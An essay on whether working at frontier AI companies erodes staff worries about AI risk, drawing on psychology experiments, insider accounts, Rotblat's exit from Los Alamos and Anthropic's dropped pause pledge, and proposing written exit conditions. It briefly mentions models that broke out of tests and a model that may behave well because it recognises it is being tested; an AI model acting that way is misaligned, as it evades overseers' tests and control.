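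Festinger and James Carlsmith published the best-known test of this in 1959. They had male students at Stanford spend an hour on very dull tasks, such as turning 48 pegs a quarter-turn at a time. Most of the students then agreed to tell the next participant, who was really working for the experimenters, that the tasks were enjoyable. Some were paid $1 for this and others $20, roughly $11 and $220 in today's money. A control group did not tell anyone the tasks were enjoyable. An interviewer then asked all the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The control group's average was −0.45, the $20 group's was −0.05 and the $1 group's was +1.35, so the students with the least reason to lie came closest to believing what they had said. Each group had only 20 students, after the experimenters excluded 11 others who were suspicious, refused or departed from the script.

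If the theory is right, very high pay might help a researcher keep her doubts, because she can defend a launch she dislikes and tell herself that she did it for the money. But people who work for a mission don't like to think this about themselves, and the company may not want them to. In Vendrov (2026), *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, a former junior employee describes a recruiter asking him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity. He was unsure whether the job depended on saying yes. After the company brought in a sushi chef for the staff, a co-founder wrote that he would have preferred rice and beans. A company like that is easy to like, but it is also harder for employees to tell themselves that they work there for the salary.

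A much larger experiment gives reason to doubt this explanation. In 2024 David Vaidis and a large group of colleagues published results from 4,898 participants, tested by 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They repeated a 1983 version of the experiment, in which people write an essay instead of telling a lie. One group wrote in favour of a policy they opposed after being reminded that they were free to refuse. A second group was simply instructed to write the same kind of essay, and a third wrote about something neutral. According to the theory, the people who felt free should have changed their minds more than those following instructions, but the laboratories found no significant difference between those two groups.

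In these experiments, people who had argued against their own view still ended up closer to the opposite view than people who had written about something neutral. So drafting the paragraph may well shift Ruth's opinion, even if dissonance is the wrong explanation. She has to look for good arguments to write it, and some may persuade her. She may also just report the attitude she thinks people expect of her. A defender of the theory could add that students who volunteer for a study feel fairly free whatever the instructions say, which would shrink the difference between groups given different instructions. None of the experiments followed anyone for years, and a student who spends a few minutes praising a policy has much less at stake than someone who defends her employer every month.

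The newer results suggest that Ruth should be careful about any work that consists of building the company's case, including work she had no choice about. If dissonance were the main danger, she would worry mostly about things she freely chose to say. In the same week that she builds the company's case, she could write the best case against the launch, as lawyers sometimes do when preparing for a trial.

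### Learning what a sensible person thinks

A new employee doesn't know which worries are normal. She watches what her colleagues react to, picks up their vocabulary, and learns which remarks lead to good conversations. After some months most of her friends may be colleagues, so disagreeing with the company also means disagreeing with them. In a well-known 1979 theory of this process, John Van Maanen and Edgar Schein distinguished employers that confirm a recruit's existing identity from those that try to strip it away and replace it, as military boot camps do. AI companies mostly confirm it, telling a worried researcher that her worry is exactly why they need her. This is much more pleasant for her than the boot camp approach and may be more persuasive.

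Ivan Vendrov's memoir describes how he set aside his doubts about Anthropic. He came to his interviews there in 2022 expecting governments to act on AI far too late. A co-founder said that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him, and Vendrov says he decided to join at that moment. By November he thought the company's alignment research didn't make sense and its commercial plans were dull. But his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders responded well to criticism, and he knew he had a weakness for grand theories, so he "swallowed" his doubts. In December a friend told him he was obviously unhappy. He felt she was right, but he couldn't win any of the debates at work, and he concluded that he needed to work harder and find better arguments.

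Vendrov may have been right to defer to them, since disagreement from many clever people who know more than you is evidence that you are wrong. But he was weighing a feeling against arguments they had spent years preparing, in a place where only arguments counted. The outcome of such a debate depends on debating skill as well as on who is right. Vendrov wrote the memoir from memory more than three years later, gives only the gist of what people said, and warns that the emotional moments are over-represented. It describes one junior employee's few months at a company that then had about forty people in its office.

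Coxon said that when he started in the industry, the job felt much like other mathematical research, and he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. A researcher in that position doesn't have to take any view of the company's aims. She can become very good at her part of the work before she asks what it is for, and by then she has a reputation and a team who depend on her.

The process doesn't always make people less afraid. Vendrov describes a lunch at which somebody said that everyone was there because of existential risk. His teammate replied that some people just thought the technology was cool, and there was an awkward pause before the subject changed. In that group, the person who wasn't worried was the exception. Elsewhere in Silicon Valley, the pressure is to seem less worried. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed many researchers at frontier companies off the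 record, told the podcast host Qureshi that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label there and that it puts young people off careful work, though technical safety research seems less affected. So what employees say about the danger depends partly on the people around them, whether or not they are worried themselves.

### When the moral question drops out of sight

In 2004, Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick used the term "ethical fading" for a process in which a person stops seeing the moral side of a decision. She sees only a business or technical decision and makes it competently, without weighing her principles against the profits. They thought that euphemisms contribute to this, and that a series of small steps does too, because people compare each decision with the last one rather than with where they started.

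Ruth's company might cut the time allowed for testing from ten weeks to eight, then to six, five, four and three. No single cut removes more than a quarter of the time, but together they remove 70 per cent. Over the same period, "this model might help criminals attack a hospital" becomes "elevated cyber uplift", and then a yellow cell in a spreadsheet headed "residual risk". Both phrases have proper technical uses, because specialists need short names for things they discuss daily, such as the risk left after safeguards. The shorthand becomes a problem when nobody in the meeting could say, or would feel comfortable saying, what the yellow cell stands for.

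In a 1999 experiment by Tenbrunsel and Messick, participants played managers who had agreed to limit pollution from their factories. They kept to the agreement less often when breaking it carried a small fine and a low chance of getting caught than when there was no fine. The fine seems to have led them to treat the decision as a business calculation instead of an ethical one. A weak release checklist could have a similar effect if staff come to ask whether a model passes instead of whether releasing it is right. A strong fine did get participants to cooperate, so the result favors serious rules over having none, though it comes from a game with invented factories.

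Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement assumes that a person still sees the moral question. Expecting to feel guilty normally stops her from doing what she thinks is wrong, but she can avoid that guilt for a particular act by describing it in a way that makes her blameless. Bandura listed eight ways of doing this, and five are easy to imagine at Ruth's company.

| Bandura's term | What a colleague might say | What would make it a fair point |
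|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | "If we wait, someone reckless gets there first." | The rival is close behind and really does test less |
| Euphemistic labelling | "We're accepting some residual risk." | Everyone present can describe the risk in plain words |
| Advantageous comparison | "Our launch is safer than theirs." | It would also be safe enough if they didn't exist |
| Diffusion of responsibility | "The whole committee signed off." | Somebody on the committee had the power to stop it and considered doing so |
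| Distortion of consequences | "Nobody has misused it so far." | Somebody has been looking for misuse |

The table's last column is there because the theory is easy to misuse. Every sentence in the table might be true, and calling one "moral disengagement" doesn't show that it is false. Bandura's list also includes dehumanising the people who may suffer. Sun met an influential person in AI who called humans "the monkeys" and worried that they would still be in charge after machines surpassed them. She doesn't think this view is common inside the companies.

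Some of the best evidence from a real workplace comes from American prisons. In 2005 Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo compared prison staff in three southern states. The execution teams scored highest on justifying executions, disowning responsibility and dehumanising prisoners. Staff who comforted the condemned prisoners and the families rejected such ideas even more strongly than guards who had nothing to do with executions. This fits the theory, but the study measured staff who were already in their roles. People who had few qualms about executions may have been readier to join the teams that carried them out. A survey that found capabilities researchers worry less than safety researchers would have the same problem.

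### Twelve launches

David Robinson's essay in The Atlantic, from 3 October 2026, describes how commitments can lose their effect when staff are too busy. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and was responsible for the safety reports on twelve frontier model launches, an average of one every three and a half months. According to 不懂经, he wrote that he and his colleagues were so busy moving from one launch to the next that they rarely had time to think about fundamental changes.

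David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, calls his colleagues smart people who work hard and try to make good choices, in a passage quoted by Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. He nevertheless thought the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He explained that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, releasing a model, finding its faults and fixing them. He told the radio presenter Scott Simon that this "worked well when we were dealing with chatbots" but was far from adequate for systems that act in the world by themselves (WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). He had joined expecting to build tools that would help people with things like their calendars.

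On this account, nobody has to change their mind. A launch has a deadline and many small tasks that will embarrass somebody if they aren't finished in time. People put off asking whether they should launch models this way at all, because that question has no deadline, and by the time the launch is over the next one has begun. Vendrov had the same problem on a smaller scale. When he complained that he never got to work on the projects he believed in, his manager advised him to work more hours to fit them in.

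A small experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, published in 1973, shows that hurry can make people with sincere values less likely to act on them. They sent 40 seminary students to give a talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 45 per cent of those who were just on time and 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. Some of the students were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but they were not significantly more likely to help. With so few students, the exact percentages are unreliable. Some of those who hurried past seemed upset when they arrived, so they had probably noticed the man and felt torn between helping him and reaching the people expecting their talk.

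Robinson's explanation, lack of time, is attractive partly because a company could act on it without anyone admitting to bad motives. It could leave a month between launches, or give a few senior safety staff no launch duties for half the year. But the explanation doesn't address who decided that staff should have so little time. If managers keep setting dates that leave no room for the fundamental question, they have in effect answered it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated models that had broken out of tests, so they were able to find time after something had gone badly wrong.

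### Weapons scientists at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied people in a comparable position, the nuclear weapons designers in Livermore, California. He had campaigned against nuclear weapons before he moved there in the 1980s to live among them, and he published his findings in 1996 as *Nuclear Rites*. He couldn't enter the secret parts of the laboratory, but he interviewed scientists, went to their churches and got to know their families.

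Some of the scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratory Gusterson studied were liberals, and some had opposed the Vietnam War. Many had joined because the physics was more interesting than the alternatives, and had given the ethics fairly little thought at the time. Over the following years they learned what he called the laboratory's central axiom, that they designed nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them, because deterrence kept the peace. Newcomers went through a long security investigation and learned what they could no longer discuss at home. Those who did well eventually took their own designs to underground tests in Nevada. Gusterson compared these tests to initiation rites. They raised a scientist's standing among his colleagues, and each successful test also made him feel that he understood the weapon and could control it.

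Something similar may happen in AI. Coxon said that staying at a frontier company is one way to cope with feeling powerless, because watching the next model train at least makes people feel involved and a little safer. An evaluator who has tested a dozen models without a disaster may feel the same. But Ruth's results are harder to interpret than those of a nuclear test, which either worked or didn't, because a model that behaves well may have recognised that it was being tested. Livermore's scientists could also say that their work succeeded every year there was no nuclear war. People at AI companies can't take comfort in the idea that nobody will ever use what they build, because it is made for people to use, millions of times a day.

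Gusterson concluded that the laboratory's scientists had learned to feel safe around nuclear weapons, while the activists had learned, through films, talks and meetings, to feel terrified of them. Each group took its own feelings for the natural response and looked for a psychological explanation of the other's. Some critics, for example, thought the scientists must be in denial, and Gusterson disagreed. A safety researcher whose friends are mostly critics of the AI companies should bear this in mind when she wonders what has happened to the people who stayed. The book can't show how much the laboratory changed anyone, because Gusterson mostly met the scientists after they had joined and had to rely on their memories of their earlier views.

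### What staff said in September 2026

In September 2026 several long-serving staff at frontier companies spoke openly about the danger of AI, which suggests that working there does not simply wear away belief in it. Besides Evan Hubinger, who gave an estimate of more than 10 per cent, Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, confirmed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that nobody is ready for what will follow if AI keeps getting smarter this quickly, according to Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*.

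These statements are strong evidence against the crudest version of the erosion claim. Hubinger also wrote, shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. An employee who had absorbed a comforting story would be unlikely to announce that at such a time. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* reports that 94 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus for the listing were devoted to warnings, including the threat to humanity's existence. The prospectus is weaker evidence, because lawyers have their own reasons to mention everything that could go wrong.

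Marks's remark about seniority is one manager's impression, and even if it is exactly right, senior staff may have become less worried over time. Suppose that early recruits to Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe at 30 per cent when they joined and now put it at 20, while later recruits have always put it at 10. The senior staff would still be twice as worried as the junior staff, despite having lost a third of their original worry. Somebody would have to ask the same people more than once to tell whether the company changes them. Senior staff also see more of what is coming, which could give them good reasons to be more worried.

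### Belief without consequences

A researcher can still believe in the danger but no longer hold the moral conclusions she once drew from it. When she joins a company, she might put the risk at 15 per cent and think that no decent person could help launch a model under those conditions. Five years later, she might give the same estimate just as seriously while helping to launch a model. Surveys that measure only risk estimates would miss this change.

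Several former and current insiders have described how people's values and worries can fail to change what they do. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic until February 2026, wrote to his colleagues that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*). Coxon said that if both sides are polite enough, one person can tell another that he is about to destroy the world, and then they hang up the video call. When Sun asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them said that they had no idea and that it was a scary time, but they carried on building. An open culture may even make it easier to carry on, because somebody who has said the worst out loud, and whose colleagues nodded, can feel that she has done something about it.

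But continuing to work can be consistent with believing that the risk is high. Hubinger's job is to look for ways to control future systems. If he thinks that somebody will build them anyway, a high estimate of the risk is a reason to stay. He also distinguishes current models, whose risk he considers low, from a future superintelligence that could emerge once AI systems improve themselves. Someone with those views can consistently help to release today's model and refuse to help build a later one. However, the refusal always lies in the future, like the repayments in Kokotajlo's moral debt. It would be more convincing if he, or anyone in his position, had said beforehand what would prompt it.

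Staff have also acted on their fears without leaving. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the July 2026 letter asking for ways to slow down the automated development of AI. Signing with so many others is fairly safe, and much safer than refusing an assignment. Hubinger and Marks took a risk somewhere in between when they contradicted their employer's publicity under their own names. Nobody seems to have asked how many of the signatories had ever turned down work because of the danger.

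### What staff may simply have learned

An employee who has become more comfortable with her company may have good reasons that she isn't allowed to share. She may have watched monitoring catch real misuse, or seen managers delay a model when it mattered. Coxon, who had reason to remember bad examples, told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)), though he expected that pressure to force it to cut corners later. He had been there for only four months, but his statement is still some evidence that the company wasn't routinely cutting corners.

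Inside knowledge doesn't seem to have made staff calmer about the technology itself. Nolan mentions a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent, and at 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's figure is at least as high and covers only the next ten years. If staff have learned something reassuring, it is probably about their own company, for example that its leaders are sincere or that it tests more carefully than its rivals. Those are the beliefs that make it easiest to stay, and outsiders can't check them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped to create it. Either or both may have drifted from the views they once shared.

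For an individual, a written record of her reasons would help to separate these explanations.

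## Recording one's reasons and checking whether they have changed

The best time to write such a record is before the first day of work, when a new employee has no friends at the company, owns no shares and knows nothing confidential that would have to be left out. Anders, the invented engineer with two offers, takes the job at the frontier company. Before he starts, he writes down why he is going, what has to be true for those reasons to hold, and what would change his mind. He also lists his exit conditions, the events after which he has decided he will leave or reconsider staying.

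### What Anders writes down

| Reason for taking the job | Belief it rests on | What would change his mind | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| His findings can delay a bad launch | Managers act on serious findings (50 per cent) | Seeing how they handle the next few | Leave if they override two in a year without giving him a reason |
| The company is more careful than its rivals | It tests its models for longer than they do (70 per cent) | A rival testing for longer | Reconsider if the company drops a public safety promise |
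| He can study models that outsiders can't use | Outside evaluators get much less access (90 per cent) | Outsiders getting the same access | Reconsider if they do |
| He will be doing safety research | His manager won't move him to products (80 per cent) | A "temporary" move that has no end date | Leave after six months spent mostly on products |

The percentages are guesses, but in two years he will be able to see whether 50% has become 80%, which he couldn't do with "fairly unsure". He also lists events that would raise his opinion of the company, such as managers postponing a launch by a month because of a test result, so that he isn't watching only for bad news.

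An admirer and a critic of the company should both be able to check a good exit condition and agree on whether it has been met. "Leave if they stop caring about safety" fails because Anders would judge it by whatever standards he has by then. He could use his calendar to check a condition such as "six months spent mostly on products".

Anders gives a dated copy to a friend who doesn't work at the company or own its shares, and who thought he should have taken the other job. The friend's copy stops him from quietly improving the original. Later entries need more care, because the friend isn't allowed to see confidential results. Anders can probably write "the first exit condition is half met", but he should ask his lawyer how much more he can add.

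Anders reviews the record on the first Sunday of February, May, August and November. The fixed dates keep him from reviewing it only after a bad week or putting it off until his shares vest. He writes down his present views before rereading the old ones, because otherwise he would tend to copy them. For each difference, he notes what he learned, who told him, and whether it would have persuaded him on the evening he wrote the first version. That last question comes closest to separating a change of mind from value drift, but it is an imperfect test because his values may already have drifted by the time he answers it. This is the main reason to let the friend read his answers.

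Anders should be free to rewrite the record at a review, provided that he keeps the old version and tells his friend why he changed it. When he first writes it, he knows less about the company than he ever will again, and a written promise could make him cling to a worry that later evidence has resolved. But if he rewrites an exit condition in the same week that it is met, the change deserves a good deal of suspicion.

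### Why he can't just remember

An experiment that Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell published in 1970 suggests that Anders could forget why he took such a big decision, even if he feels he never would. They asked students how much control students should have over the courses their university offered. About a week later, the students wrote an essay against their own position, which moved many of them towards the view they had argued for. Bem and McConnell then asked some of the students for their present opinion and others to recall their answer from the week before. The recalled answers looked much like the new opinions. Students whose views had moved generally thought they had felt that way all along.

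Few people care much about course lists, and Anders may well remember a career decision better. But George Goethals and Richard Reckman found much the same in 1973 with a far more heated subject, the bussing of pupils to desegregate American schools. Participants discussed it with a well-prepared pupil who was secretly working with the experimenters and argued against their view. Afterwards, they changed their views and remembered their original views as closer to the new ones than they had been.

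Experiments on "choice blindness" suggest that people can also explain choices they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some rounds the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they readily gave reasons, sometimes mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had.

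Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried something similar with moral opinions in 2012. They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with statements on a form, then secretly reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had supported a policy appeared to have opposed it. When asked to read out and discuss their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. Some may have noticed and been too polite to object. Participants also had not lived with these answers for long, so the experiment is weak evidence about convictions that have shaped a career.

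The quality of the explanations is worrying for Anders. If his views drift, he will probably have a fluent explanation of why he always held the new ones, and it will feel like a memory.

### How often commitments fade

Some figures on value drift come from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Many AI safety researchers belong to the movement or came from it. Savoie (2018), in *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, looked back at 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement, about five years earlier. All of them had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by running a local group.

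He sorted them by roughly how much of their lives they gave to the cause. Nine of the 16 people at about 50 per cent were still at that level five years later, as were eight of the 22 at about 10 per cent. The other 21 of the 38, or 55 per cent, had become noticeably less involved, and nobody had moved from the lower group to the higher one. Most of those he talked to had been very confident that they would stay altruistic. Many had since started a job, moved to another city, married or had children.

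Savoie concluded that about 30 per cent of the more dedicated group drifted, compared with about 60 per cent of the less dedicated group. But his own counts give 44 per cent (7 of 16) and 64 per cent (14 of 22). With so few people, a gap of that size would appear about one time in five even if both groups were equally likely to drift.

The 38 were also his acquaintances, and he included only those he had kept in touch with enough to know what they had gone on to do. He thought this made his figure too low, since he tends to lose touch with people who leave. A more basic problem is that he measured what people did, which can change while their values stay the same. One commenter on the post, who had recently had a baby, found that other effective altruists assumed she no longer cared about her impact, which she called insulting and untrue. She may have had the same values but less time to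 act on them.

A later set of 18 interviews, which used similar entry criteria, has the opposite weakness because it relied on what people said about themselves. Three thought they had moved away from the movement's values, and two of them blamed burnout at least partly. Nine thought they were generally unlikely to drift, although the interviewer put the usual rate at about 40 to 50 per cent over five years, based on Savoie's count and Peter Hurford's post about a survey of the movement. The interviewer had tried to find people who had left altogether, but none agreed to talk, so the interviewees were mostly people who had stayed committed. Fifteen said that losing touch with the community could make them or others stop.

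Anders can't use these figures to estimate his own chance of drifting. Savoie deliberately didn't count a change of cause as drift, so an engineer who left safety research to build more capable models, and devoted as much of his life to the new work, would have counted as stable. The confidence of the people who drifted is a more useful finding, because it means Anders's own confidence is little evidence that he won't drift.

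### Exit conditions as if-then plans

An exit condition is a plan of the form "if this happens, I will do that". Psychologists call such plans "implementation intentions" and have studied them for decades. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants, comparing people who had made such a plan with people who typically had only the goal. The plans improved success in reaching goals by 0.65 standard deviations, so the average person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of those without one. The plans help because somebody who has decided in advance notices the moment when it comes and acts without having to deliberate again.

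That is an impressive effect for something that takes a minute, but most of the goals were things like exercising, taking pills or finishing a piece of coursework. The moment to act was easy to recognise ("after breakfast") and came within days or weeks, and acting required little sacrifice. Anders's moment may come in three years and look ambiguous, and he could lose a million dollars and most of his friends by acting on it. He will certainly deliberate again when it comes, and he probably should.

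The plans also help people do what they still want to do, and work better for people strongly committed to the goal. Someone who planned to run after breakfast usually still wants to be fit at breakfast time. If Anders has drifted, he no longer has the goal his plan was meant to serve, and nothing in this research suggests that he would still follow the plan.

He can make the first step more like what the experiments tested. For example, "If managers override a second serious finding, I will phone my friend that weekend" commits him to one easy action soon after a clear event. The friend has the list and can ask about the rest of it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works for people in jobs like his, but the plan only has to get him to make a phone call, which is much easier than resigning.

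### Joseph Rotblat's reason

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project for one reason and left when it no longer held. His experiments in Warsaw in early 1939 showed that splitting a uranium atom releases neutrons, and he calculated that a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says that he tried to put the idea out of his mind because he believed scientists should not make weapons, but kept worrying that German scientists would have fewer scruples. That August he asked his old teacher, Ludwik Wertenstein, what to do. Rotblat recalled in 1989, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, that Wertenstein wouldn't decide for him but said he would not do such work himself.

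Germany invaded Poland two days after Rotblat left Warsaw for Liverpool, trapping his wife, who had been too ill to travel with him. In November he proposed research on a bomb to James Chadwick, the head of his laboratory. In his 1985 essay he wrote that he had persuaded himself that the only way to stop Hitler from using such a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never meant anyone to use it, even against Germany. By 1985 he thought this reasoning foolish, because Hitler might well have made the destruction of London his last order, whatever the consequences.

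Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944 and saw almost at once that his reason was weak. If the Americans needed such vast resources and still weren't close, the Germans were very unlikely to get there first. He stayed because he couldn't rule out that they had found a short cut. In March, over dinner at the Chadwicks' house, General Groves shocked him deeply by remarking that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany. The physicist Niels Bohr talked to him about the arms race that might follow the war. Late in the year, Chadwick told him that according to intelligence reports the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave.

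When Joseph Rotblat was leaving Los Alamos, security officers used a thick file to accuse him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He refuted the accusation by showing that some of the dates were impossible, but they still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. They agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944 and never saw her again. According to the US Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*, he was the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons.

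Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, a museum's reprint of part of his essay, he explains why he thought they stayed. The most common reason they gave was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right before debating how to use the result. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He believed that all these groups, who had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide.

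He pieced this together from conversations, some much later, so it is a critic's impression of why others disagreed with him. The reason about Japan was also serious, whatever one thinks of the decision, because that war was still killing people. But many of them had joined for a different reason. A physicist who had written down his reasons for joining would have seen that his original reason no longer applied and that he was now staying for a new one. He could then have asked whether he would have crossed the Atlantic for the new reason alone.

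Rotblat kept no such record, as far as anyone has reported, and his story shows why one would have helped. He first told it publicly more than 40 years later. He remembered arriving in January 1944 and hearing the news about Germany in October, but the Department of Energy dates these events to mid-February and November. His versions of the general's remark also differ. In the essay, the general spoke of the bomb's "real purpose", and in a 1986 interview, of its "whole purpose". In the 1989 interview, he mentioned only one of its purposes, which is much less shocking. Rotblat admitted in the essay that he didn't have the exact words, though he was sure of the meaning.

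Joseph Rotblat's papers contradict parts of his account in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), according to *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013). His biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that he was partly pushed out, as Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. In Brown's account, Groves was alarmed that French scientists on the project wanted to visit their old boss in Paris, a known Communist. It suited Chadwick to calm things down by removing people who weren't British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Brown (2025) calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than the essay's moral account, but "no less noble". Rotblat had warned at the start of the essay that he was leaving out personal matters, and that they were not unimportant.

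The remark about the Soviets shocked him, but he stayed for about eight more months. He told a physicist who wrote about him in The New York Review of Books in 2005 that the news about Germany, which bore directly on his reason for joining, finally made him leave. But by his own account, he had thought a German bomb very unlikely for most of 1944. If he had written down "I will leave when I think the chance is below 5 per cent", he might have left in the spring, or at least have had to explain to himself why he hadn't.

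### Eight quarters

After two years Anders has eight quarterly reviews. His opinion of the company rose in seven and fell in one. If the changes were like fair coin tosses, there would be 256 equally likely sequences. Eight of these contain exactly seven rises and one contains eight, so the chance of seven or more rises would be 9 in 256, or 3.5 per cent.

This looks like fairly strong evidence that something other than the facts has been changing his views. He should allow for the possibility that he noticed the pattern only because it was striking. Seven or more changes in the same direction, up or down, would happen by chance 7 per cent of the time, and if 100 people in a company kept such records, three or four would see at least seven rises by luck. The bigger problem is that this calculation treats each change as a coin toss, when unbiased beliefs don't have to rise and fall equally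 often.

His belief that managers act on serious findings started at 50 per cent. Suppose that managers who act on them never have a serious incident, and that managers who ignore them have one every five quarters on average. A quiet first quarter should then raise his belief to about 56 per cent, and an incident should lower it to zero. He has a 90 per cent chance of a quiet quarter, which would add 5.6 points, and a 10 per cent chance of an incident, which would subtract 50. These changes cancel out on average, as they should, because if he expected to be more confident next quarter, he should be more confident already.

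| Quiet quarters so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His belief, if he hears of every incident | 50% | 56% | 61% | 71% | 86% |
| His belief, if he hears of only half | 50% | 53% | 55% | 60% | 70% |

The chance of eight quiet quarters in a row is 58 per cent. So even if Anders weighed all the evidence perfectly, his opinion of his managers would more likely than not rise in all eight. The 3.5 per cent figure is correct for coin tosses, but judging Anders by it would mean faulting him for learning from a run of good news. Comparing notes with colleagues doesn't help much, because they have lived through the same eight quarters.

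A more useful check is whether the evidence justifies the total change in his belief. If he reached 95 per cent after two quiet quarters, he moved much too far, although a count of two rises out of two would look harmless. If he reached 86 per cent after eight quiet quarters, he did nothing wrong on these assumptions. But if his company restricts information so tightly that he would hear of only half the incidents, he should have stopped at 70 per cent.

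An incident is the best test. His small increases in confidence were justified only because he was prepared to lower it sharply after bad news. If he hears that managers ignored a finding and a serious accident followed, but drops only from 86 per cent to 80 because he thinks the circumstances were unusual, he has kept the increases without accepting the large drop that justified them. Real evidence is less clear-cut than in this example, so he might reasonably drop to 30 per cent instead of zero. Before he knows what news he will get, he can write down roughly how much each kind should change his confidence.

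By the same reasoning, a researcher who criticizes the company and expects a disaster may grow slightly less worried each quarter for years without having been co-opted by anyone.

### When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Many Anthropic employees had reason for such a review when version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed a commitment to pause. The policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models that reached certain dangerous abilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic had written that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic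 ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic (2026) called its old rules "if-then" commitments, and some of its reasons for changing them show why such commitments are hard to keep. The company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were out. The company had also hoped that governments would act by the time models became this capable, but the political mood had turned towards competition and growth. Finally, it thought that some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company alone, and cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

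In place of the pledge, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promised to publish nonbinding safety goals and grade itself on them. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

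In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything, and many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business. They also ask why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't keep one.

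Anthropic's first reason is a good argument for rewriting the thresholds but a weaker one for removing the pause, since a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has some reason to be more careful. Anthropic says it did apply the stricter safeguards in such cases. The third reason is even harder to accept, because the pause was meant for situations where the necessary safeguards are out of reach. A defender can answer that a lone pause would hand the lead to less careful companies. That may be true, but people were already making that argument when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023, and what had really changed since then was that governments had failed to act.

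Leila, an invented researcher, joined Anthropic in 2024. She wrote that she trusted the company mainly because it had promised to pause, and that she would reconsider within a month if it withdrew the promise for any reason. In March 2026 that condition was clearly met. The condition "leave if Anthropic releases a model without the safeguards its policy requires" would not have been met, because the company changed the policy before reaching the safety levels it thought it might be unable to meet. An exit condition that refers to an employer's rules should also cover what happens if the employer changes them.

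By then Leila has heard the company's reasons from colleagues she likes, and the pledge has started to seem naive to her. She can ask whether she would have accepted the same reasons in 2024, or from OpenAI. If she wrote in her record that she expected governments to have acted by 2026, their failure to act is evidence, and she may have changed her mind for a good reason. If she wrote "they will be under pressure to drop this, and that is when it will matter", she foresaw the competition and decided beforehand that it was no excuse. A colleague who joined only to study the newest models might find that every reason on her own list still holds, and could stay without inconsistency.

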